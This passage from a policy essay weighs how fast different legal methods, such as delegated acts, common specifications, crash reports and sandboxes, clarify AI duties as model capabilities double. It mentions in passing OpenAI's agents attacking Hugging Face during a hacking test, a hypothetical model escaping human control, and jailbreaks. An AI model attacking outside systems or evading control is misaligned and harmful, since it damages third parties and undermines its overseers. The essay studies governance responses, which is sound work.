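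New models come out even more often than the horizon doubles. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, METR added eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to its chart, which doesn't cover every release.

### Forty-one months in doublings

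The first standard for the AI Act took 41 months. Seven months per doubling is close to METR's long-run figure and four months is close to the recent one:

41 ÷ 7 ≈ 6 doublings

41 ÷ 4 ≈ 10 doublings

Six doublings make the tasks 64 times as long, and ten make them about 1,000 times as long. Actual models give a rough check on which rate is right. GPT-4, the leading public model in May 2023, had a horizon of roughly five minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. That is about 144 times as long, or slightly more than seven doublings in 33 months. Each doubling therefore took about four and a half months, which is closer to the faster rate.

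The doubling time is more reliable than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon, which is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model.

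Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that it was much easier for models to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

There is also a dispute about how well the measure applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected tasks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as those in Google's. METR says its own tasks are much tidier than most jobs.

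A constant gap of that size wouldn't affect the number of doublings, but Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the projections. Even if the true doubling time were eight months, there would still have been five doublings while the EU waited for its first AI standard.

### What has to change with the models

The number of doublings doesn't make the standard on quality management out of date, because well-drafted duties, such as keeping records or reporting incidents, can outlast many generations of models.

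The comparison matters where the right answer depends on what models can do. Article 55 requires tests that reflect "the state of the art", and METR's revisions to its tests show how quickly that changes. METR published its first set of time horizons in March 2025 and added tasks in January 2026. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it published results with harder tasks. If a committee had written the 2025 tasks into a standard, it would have had to revise the standard twice in 20 months, half the time the EU took to produce one standard about procedures.

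Standards also go out of date unless someone revises them. When Congress created OSHA, it told the agency to adopt existing industry standards within two years and let it skip the usual procedure. Hundreds of OSHA's requirements still rest on about 200 such standards. GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since OSHA adopted them, despite decades of new technology and machinery.

Task length is also a poor measure of danger, because a risk can stay small while task length doubles several times and then jump when models learn to do something new. By July 2026, OpenAI needed to know how securely the law required it to isolate a test of hacking agents, which hardly any developer had needed to know in May 2023.

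### Noticing, deciding and complying

The 41 months cover only the time it took to decide what one part of the law requires. Somebody has to notice the risk before that, and companies have to act afterwards. A faster committee or court would not shorten either of those steps.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, recognized the risk of dust explosions early and recommended that OSHA write a rule on it. Two years later, a sugar dust explosion at a refinery in Georgia killed 14 workers. Three years after that, iron dust explosions at another site killed five more. Nearly six years after the recommendation, OSHA still had no rule, according to a statement to the Senate HELP Committee.

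Problems are likely to be harder to notice with AI, because much of the evidence is inside the companies, and even they can miss it. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack from Hugging Face, and a clearer definition of "reasonable" would not have sped up that discovery.

Compliance can take longer than either. In October 2019, Dun & Bradstreet lost its challenge to the order to explain CK's credit assessment, and more than five years later she was still in court trying to get the explanation. The AI Act has a similar delay built in, since the duty covered by the new quality management standard won't bind any provider until December 2027.

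Companies sometimes comply before anyone has decided what the law means. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within weeks of the Italian ban, and the courts still haven't ruled on whether it had broken the GDPR. In New York, by contrast, few employers published an audit even though the law defined their duty. Interpreting a law faster therefore does little good if the main obstacle is that nobody checks whether companies comply.

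### When the first case comes too late

Courts must also wait for somebody to sue, and in most accident lawsuits that person must already have suffered a loss. US federal courts require any plaintiff to show a concrete injury, or at least an imminent one. Courts therefore develop negligence law in response to accidents. Judge Learned Hand used the facts of a barge's sinking to work out what a careful owner does, and other owners could then adjust.

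Defining a duty after an accident works only if society can recover from the accident. The Pinto's fuel tank killed people, but carmakers could build the next car differently. If a model helped somebody release a pandemic virus, or permanently escaped human control, a judgment five years later on what reasonable care had required would be of little use, and no developer could pay the damages. For harm of this kind, companies need to know what the duty requires before they act. That is a strong reason to prefer what Kaplow calls a rule, or at least guidance firm enough to work like one.

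The usual reply is that courts can learn from near-misses, which are more common than disasters. No one is known to have been injured in the attack on Hugging Face, yet California sued OpenAI four months later. The Attorney General didn't need a victim, because the Unfair Competition Law lets him seek penalties and an order about future conduct without proving that anyone lost money. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also fine a provider of a powerful model for failing to assess the model's risks, even if no one has been hurt.

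This reply is good for some risks, especially when a near-miss has a victim who can report it, as Hugging Face did. If a model gives a would-be poisoner nearly all the help he needs and he then gives up, there may be no victim to report it. SB 53 apparently didn't require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face attack. The lessons are also narrow, since a ruling on how to isolate hacking tests would offer very little guidance on how to stop a model from teaching virology.

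Even a law that lets officials act early may require evidence they can't get in time. OSHA can issue emergency rules against urgent hazards, but GAO reported in 2012 that it had not done so since 1983 because it found the necessary evidence hard to compile. The agency relied instead on enforcement and education, including an open-ended duty on employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. In 2009 it used that duty against a large retailer without waiting for a rule about crowds, but only after a holiday crowd had crushed an employee to death.

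Near-miss cases can also be slow, or end without resolving the legal question. California's suit has only just begun, and a settlement like the one in Megan Garcia's case would not clarify how much isolation the law requires of other developers.

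## Which methods fill gaps faster, and what do they cost?

Regulators don't always have to wait for a victim or a lawsuit. The FCC took only 18 days to rule on AI voices, but that question was easy. For harder questions, legislatures and regulators have tried other shortcuts, most of which save time at one stage but lose some of it at another.

### Changing a number without a new law

California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, but the European Commission can itself change the AI Act's threshold for models with systemic risk, now 10^25 operations. *Article 51* of the Act requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art.

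The European Commission changes the threshold by adopting a delegated act, and its *Article 97* sets out the steps. The Commission consults experts chosen by the member states, adopts the act, and notifies the Parliament and the Council. Either can block the act within three months or extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. The Commission also normally invites public comments on a draft. It allowed four weeks for a regulation on enforcement procedure in March 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). An uncontested change could therefore become law about four months after officials have a draft.

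The Commission has been slow to use its delegated powers under the AI Act. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The official text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. *Companion legislation*, an undated overview by Austria's telecoms regulator, RTR, lists ten entries for delegated powers under the Act and reports that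 the Commission had used none of them.

One reason for the delay may be that experts can't easily say whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives an argument for each. Better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing power, which argues for a lower threshold, but that would cover more models than the AI Office can examine. The Commission has to decide whether to cover every model above a certain level of ability or only the most advanced ones. Erben and colleagues would aim for the top 10 to 20 models, raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it twice a year. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, it would catch up with a tenfold increase in the threshold in about a year and a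 half.

They also suggest tying the threshold to a formula, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act contains no such formula. A formula would remove the wait for officials to act, but a company's duties would then depend on how much computing power a competitor reported using. A deadline would be simpler. The July 2026 amendment gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts on overlaps with product safety law, but sets no deadline for using its power to change the threshold.

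### When the standard does not arrive

If CEN and CENELEC fail to deliver a harmonised standard, the Commission can write a substitute, called *common specifications*. It adopts them by implementing act, after a vote by a committee of member state officials. Providers that follow them get the same presumption of conformity as with a harmonised standard, while other providers must show that their own solutions are at least as good. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specifications.

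The European Commission's *Article 41* allows this only if the Commission has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, neglected fundamental rights or departed from the request. There must also be no expectation that a suitable standard will be cited "within a reasonable period". The missed deadlines for high-risk AI satisfy the condition about delay. But CEN and CENELEC's promise to finish by the end of 2026 made it harder to argue that no standards were coming, and each new promise can postpone the substitute.

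By October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. It would have to do so before adopting common specifications, so they are not a quick way to clarify Article 55.

Officials aren't necessarily faster than committees, either. The EU's 2017 law on medical devices also covers some products with no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and lasers for removing tattoos, but its requirements for these products depended on common specifications from the Commission. These were originally due by May 2020. The EU extended the deadline by a year during the pandemic, and the Commission adopted the specifications in December 2022, two and a half years after the original deadline.

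Article 56 provides two more substitutes, both for general-purpose models. The Commission could write common rules if nobody had finished a code of practice by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, according to the text published by Mishcon de Reya. The experts delivered the code about three weeks before that date, and the prospect of Commission rules may have helped. The EU AI Act also lets the Commission give a code "general validity", but the effect of doing so is unsettled. RTR takes it to make the code binding, which would require Meta to follow a code it refused to sign. The Portuguese government's *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts* describes it only as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance.

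### Duties that move by themselves

A legislature can also write a duty that changes without an amendment. Article 55 requires tests that reflect "the state of the art", so the duty becomes stricter when researchers develop a better test. The July 2026 amendment uses the same technique in its ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Under the preamble to the amended EU AI Act, a provider's safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Without the second condition, providers could comply even if the whole industry's safeguards were poor.

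Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on this kind of wording in August 1978, in a case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The Atomic Energy Act required the precautions that were necessary according to the state of science and technology, and a lower court doubted that parliament could leave so much open. The Constitutional Court upheld the wording, partly because a fixed safety rule would fall behind what scientists knew and so protect people less well.

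The authority or the court still has to find out what the state of the art is now, and what it was on the day in question. Suppose a judge in 2029 has to decide whether OpenAI properly isolated its tests of July 2026. She would need to know how other laboratories isolated theirs that month. The laboratories keep many of those details secret, so OpenAI may not have known them either. Only a few companies build such models, so their practices can become the state of the art simply because there is nothing else to compare them with.

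### Crash reports for automated cars

Regulators can also begin by collecting facts. In June 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had no specific safety standard for automated driving, but it had the power to demand information. It ordered 108 carmakers and technology companies to report serious crashes within a day of learning of them if an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system had been on within 30 seconds of impact. The order took effect almost immediately because it demanded information and set no rule about how cars should drive.

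The reports help NHTSA apply a much older open term. Under US law, a carmaker must recall a vehicle with a defect that poses an "unreasonable risk" to safety. Each recall helps clarify what those words mean for automated cars. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes, because the software misjudged how a truck being towed backwards would move. Waymo had updated its fleet by mid-January and filed a recall of 444 vehicles in February. Other developers could see from the public recall notice that they should check how their own software handled towed vehicles.

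Bigger cases took longer. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. Twenty-eight months later, in December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and updated their software to make drivers pay more attention. NHTSA opened another inquiry the following April because some updated cars had crashed.

The method also depends on honest reports. In October 2023, another car threw a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company recalled 950 cars that November and paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2024. Some dangers never appear in the reports because the order covers only crashes. NHTSA learned partly from a video on the news in September 2025 that Waymo's cars were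 passing stopped school buses, and Waymo issued a recall that December.

An order that an agency can issue quickly is also easy to loosen. NHTSA amended this one in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The 2025 version extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. It also stopped requiring reports of crashes involving driver-assistance cars if the only consequence was that a vehicle needed towing.

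AI law includes the reporting half of this method. California receives incident reports under SB 53, but the office that collects them cannot order a recall. The EU's AI Office can require a provider to restrict or recall a model, so it is better able to make providers change their practices in response to a report.

### Emergency rules and interim guidance

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, can issue an emergency standard without consulting anyone if workers face a "grave danger" and the standard is necessary. OSHA then has six months to replace it with a permanent one. One of the two emergency standards it issued during the Covid-19 pandemic, published on 5 November 2021, required employers with at least 100 workers to make sure staff were vaccinated or tested weekly. One appeals court blocked the standard the next day, another revived it in December, and the Supreme Court blocked it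 again on 13 January 2022, 69 days after publication. The majority thought Congress had let OSHA regulate the dangers of work, but not a risk people face everywhere. An agency that used an old, general statute to issue emergency rules on frontier models would face much the same objection.

The Commission's emergency power would be narrower. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft regulation that would let the Commission order a provider to keep a general-purpose model off the market before the Commission had finished its case. The order would rest on a provisional reading of the Act and bind only that provider, which could ask the EU courts to suspend it.

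Interim guidance carries less risk because it doesn't bind anyone, but judges sometimes strike it down too. In December 2022 the US health department warned hospitals about tracking tools on their public web pages. It said a visitor's IP address, combined with a visit to a page about an illness, could count as protected health information. Hospitals sued, and in June 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down that interpretation. During those 18 months, cautious hospitals had an incentive to remove tools that the judge later said the law allowed.

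### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose that legislators begin with principles for frontier AI, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level". Regulators would supervise companies closely and build their own expertise, and rules would replace the principles as good practice became clear.

Specific rules could come sooner for some subjects than for others. Schuett and colleagues considered how specific the requirements for nine safety practices could already be. They think legislators could write a rule now on what developers must report about their models. Methods of preventing misuse change too fast for such a rule, so a standards body could set a goal, such as a certain resistance to *jailbreaks* (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and let developers choose the method. A developer might also have to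 submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

The proposal depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if these are wrong. The weakest assumption may be that regulators can judge companies' methods better than they can write detailed rules. Judging a safety case takes experts, and the AI Office began with few of them.

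British bank regulation shows what can happen when supervision falls short. In April 2007 the Financial Services Authority announced that it would rely more on principles and less on detailed rules. That September, customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, and the regulator's own review later found serious failings in how it had supervised the bank. In March 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

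The EU has taken the first step in this sequence with Article 55 and the code of practice. The later steps have no timetable, and the Commission's slowness over the compute threshold suggests they need one.

### Safe harbours and hired auditors

A *safe harbour* protects a company from some or all liability if it follows an approved programme. Deciding that a programme is sufficient is easier than deciding the least a company must do, which a safe harbour leaves open.

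The US has a safe harbour for children's privacy, under which a website that follows an industry programme approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counts as complying with the FTC's rules. The FTC approved the first programme in early 2001, less than a year after the rules took effect. But the organisations that run these programmes earn their money from the websites they check. In 2014 the FTC accused one of them, TRUSTe, of skipping promised yearly reviews more than 1,000 times across its privacy seals, and TRUSTe settled.

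An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who picks the auditor. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan compared ordinary audits with repeat measurements at the same plants. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. This cut false reports of compliance by 80%, and the factories also polluted less.

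The same design could work for AI, although qualified auditors are scarcer than they were in Gujarat, where many could measure smoke. Few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and some of them rely on the developers for access. Until more organisations can do this testing, a regulator could at least choose the auditor itself and collect the fee.

### Sandboxes and shared learning

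In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision and gets advice on what the law requires. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the Act in the sandbox, though it must still pay for any damage it causes. Every member state originally had to have a sandbox by August 2026, but the July amendment moved the deadline to August 2027.

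Britain's financial regulator opened an early regulatory sandbox in 2016. It received 69 applications for the first round and accepted 24. About 90% of the firms that completed their tests moved towards a wider launch. That is good evidence that sandboxes help firms, but it doesn't show whether anybody else learned what the law meant.

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) observes that sandboxes mainly serve the companies inside them, and that national priorities may lead several countries to study the same question while no country studies others. To address this, it proposes mapping who is learning what, by type of AI system, by the interest at stake (such as health or fundamental rights) and by type of activity, from staff training to enforcement. Lessons would then pass in a common data format to the people who revise guidelines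 and standards.

Nobody has yet shown that this plan works. It requires a lot of coordination. Lewis and colleagues count ten agencies in Ireland that supervise products under the EU laws concerned, and nine more bodies that protect fundamental rights. Secrecy is another obstacle, because the report an authority writes at the end of a sandbox project becomes public only if the company agrees. A competitor with the same question may therefore have to ask it again.

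### How the methods compare

| Method | Speed | Legal durability | Expertise needed | Exposure to industry influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on a threshold | About four months once drafted | High | Moderate | Moderate, often through national governments |
| Common specifications | Can take years | High until a standard replaces them | High, since officials write the text | Lower than in standards committees |
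| State-of-the-art duty | Immediate, but years until a ruling | High | High, for judges too | High where few companies set the practice |
| Incident reports and recalls | Days for reports, weeks to years for recalls | High for reports, lower for disputed recalls | Moderate | Moderate, since companies write the reports |
| Emergency rule | Immediate | Low | High, to prove the emergency | Low at first |
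| Principles, then rules | Immediate for principles, years for rules | High for principles, untested for rules | Very high | High if supervision is weak |
| Safe harbour with auditors | About a year | High for companies that qualify | High for auditors, lower for the regulator | High if companies choose the auditor |
| Sandbox | Months per company | Low outside the sandbox | Moderate | High |

The ratings are rough, and most are based on one or two cases, but the fastest methods tend to avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable. NHTSA could demand crash reports immediately because it didn't have to decide how safe a robotaxi must be. The vaccination standard did impose a disputed answer immediately, but it lasted only ten weeks.

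Incident reports look like the best place to start for frontier AI. They need no agreement on what "reasonable" means, and they supply evidence that every other method lacks. But they would have to cover escapes and near-misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out.

### Does speed cost a fair hearing?

Lawyers and companies often object that fast methods skip consultation. Consultation can improve a rule, as it did with the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models. Fast methods also give companies less notice. A developer that plans a training run months ahead can't easily adapt to a rule that appears partway through, and a fine for breaking such a rule would be hard to defend.

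The usual answer is to make fast rules provisional. A rule that expires after six or twelve months can do only limited damage if it is wrong, and the regulator can hold the consultation while the rule is in force. The regulator can also waive fines for anything a company did before the rule was published. These safeguards meet the objection about notice quite well. They help less when a company has to keep a model off the market for six months, because METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, can double in that time.

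Expiry dates also end good rules. OSHA's other emergency standard of 2021 required masks, ventilation and distancing to protect health workers from Covid-19. The six months ran out in December, as a new wave of infections was filling hospitals. OSHA had not finished a permanent standard, so it withdrew nearly everything except the record-keeping duties. It formally gave up on the permanent version in January 2025.
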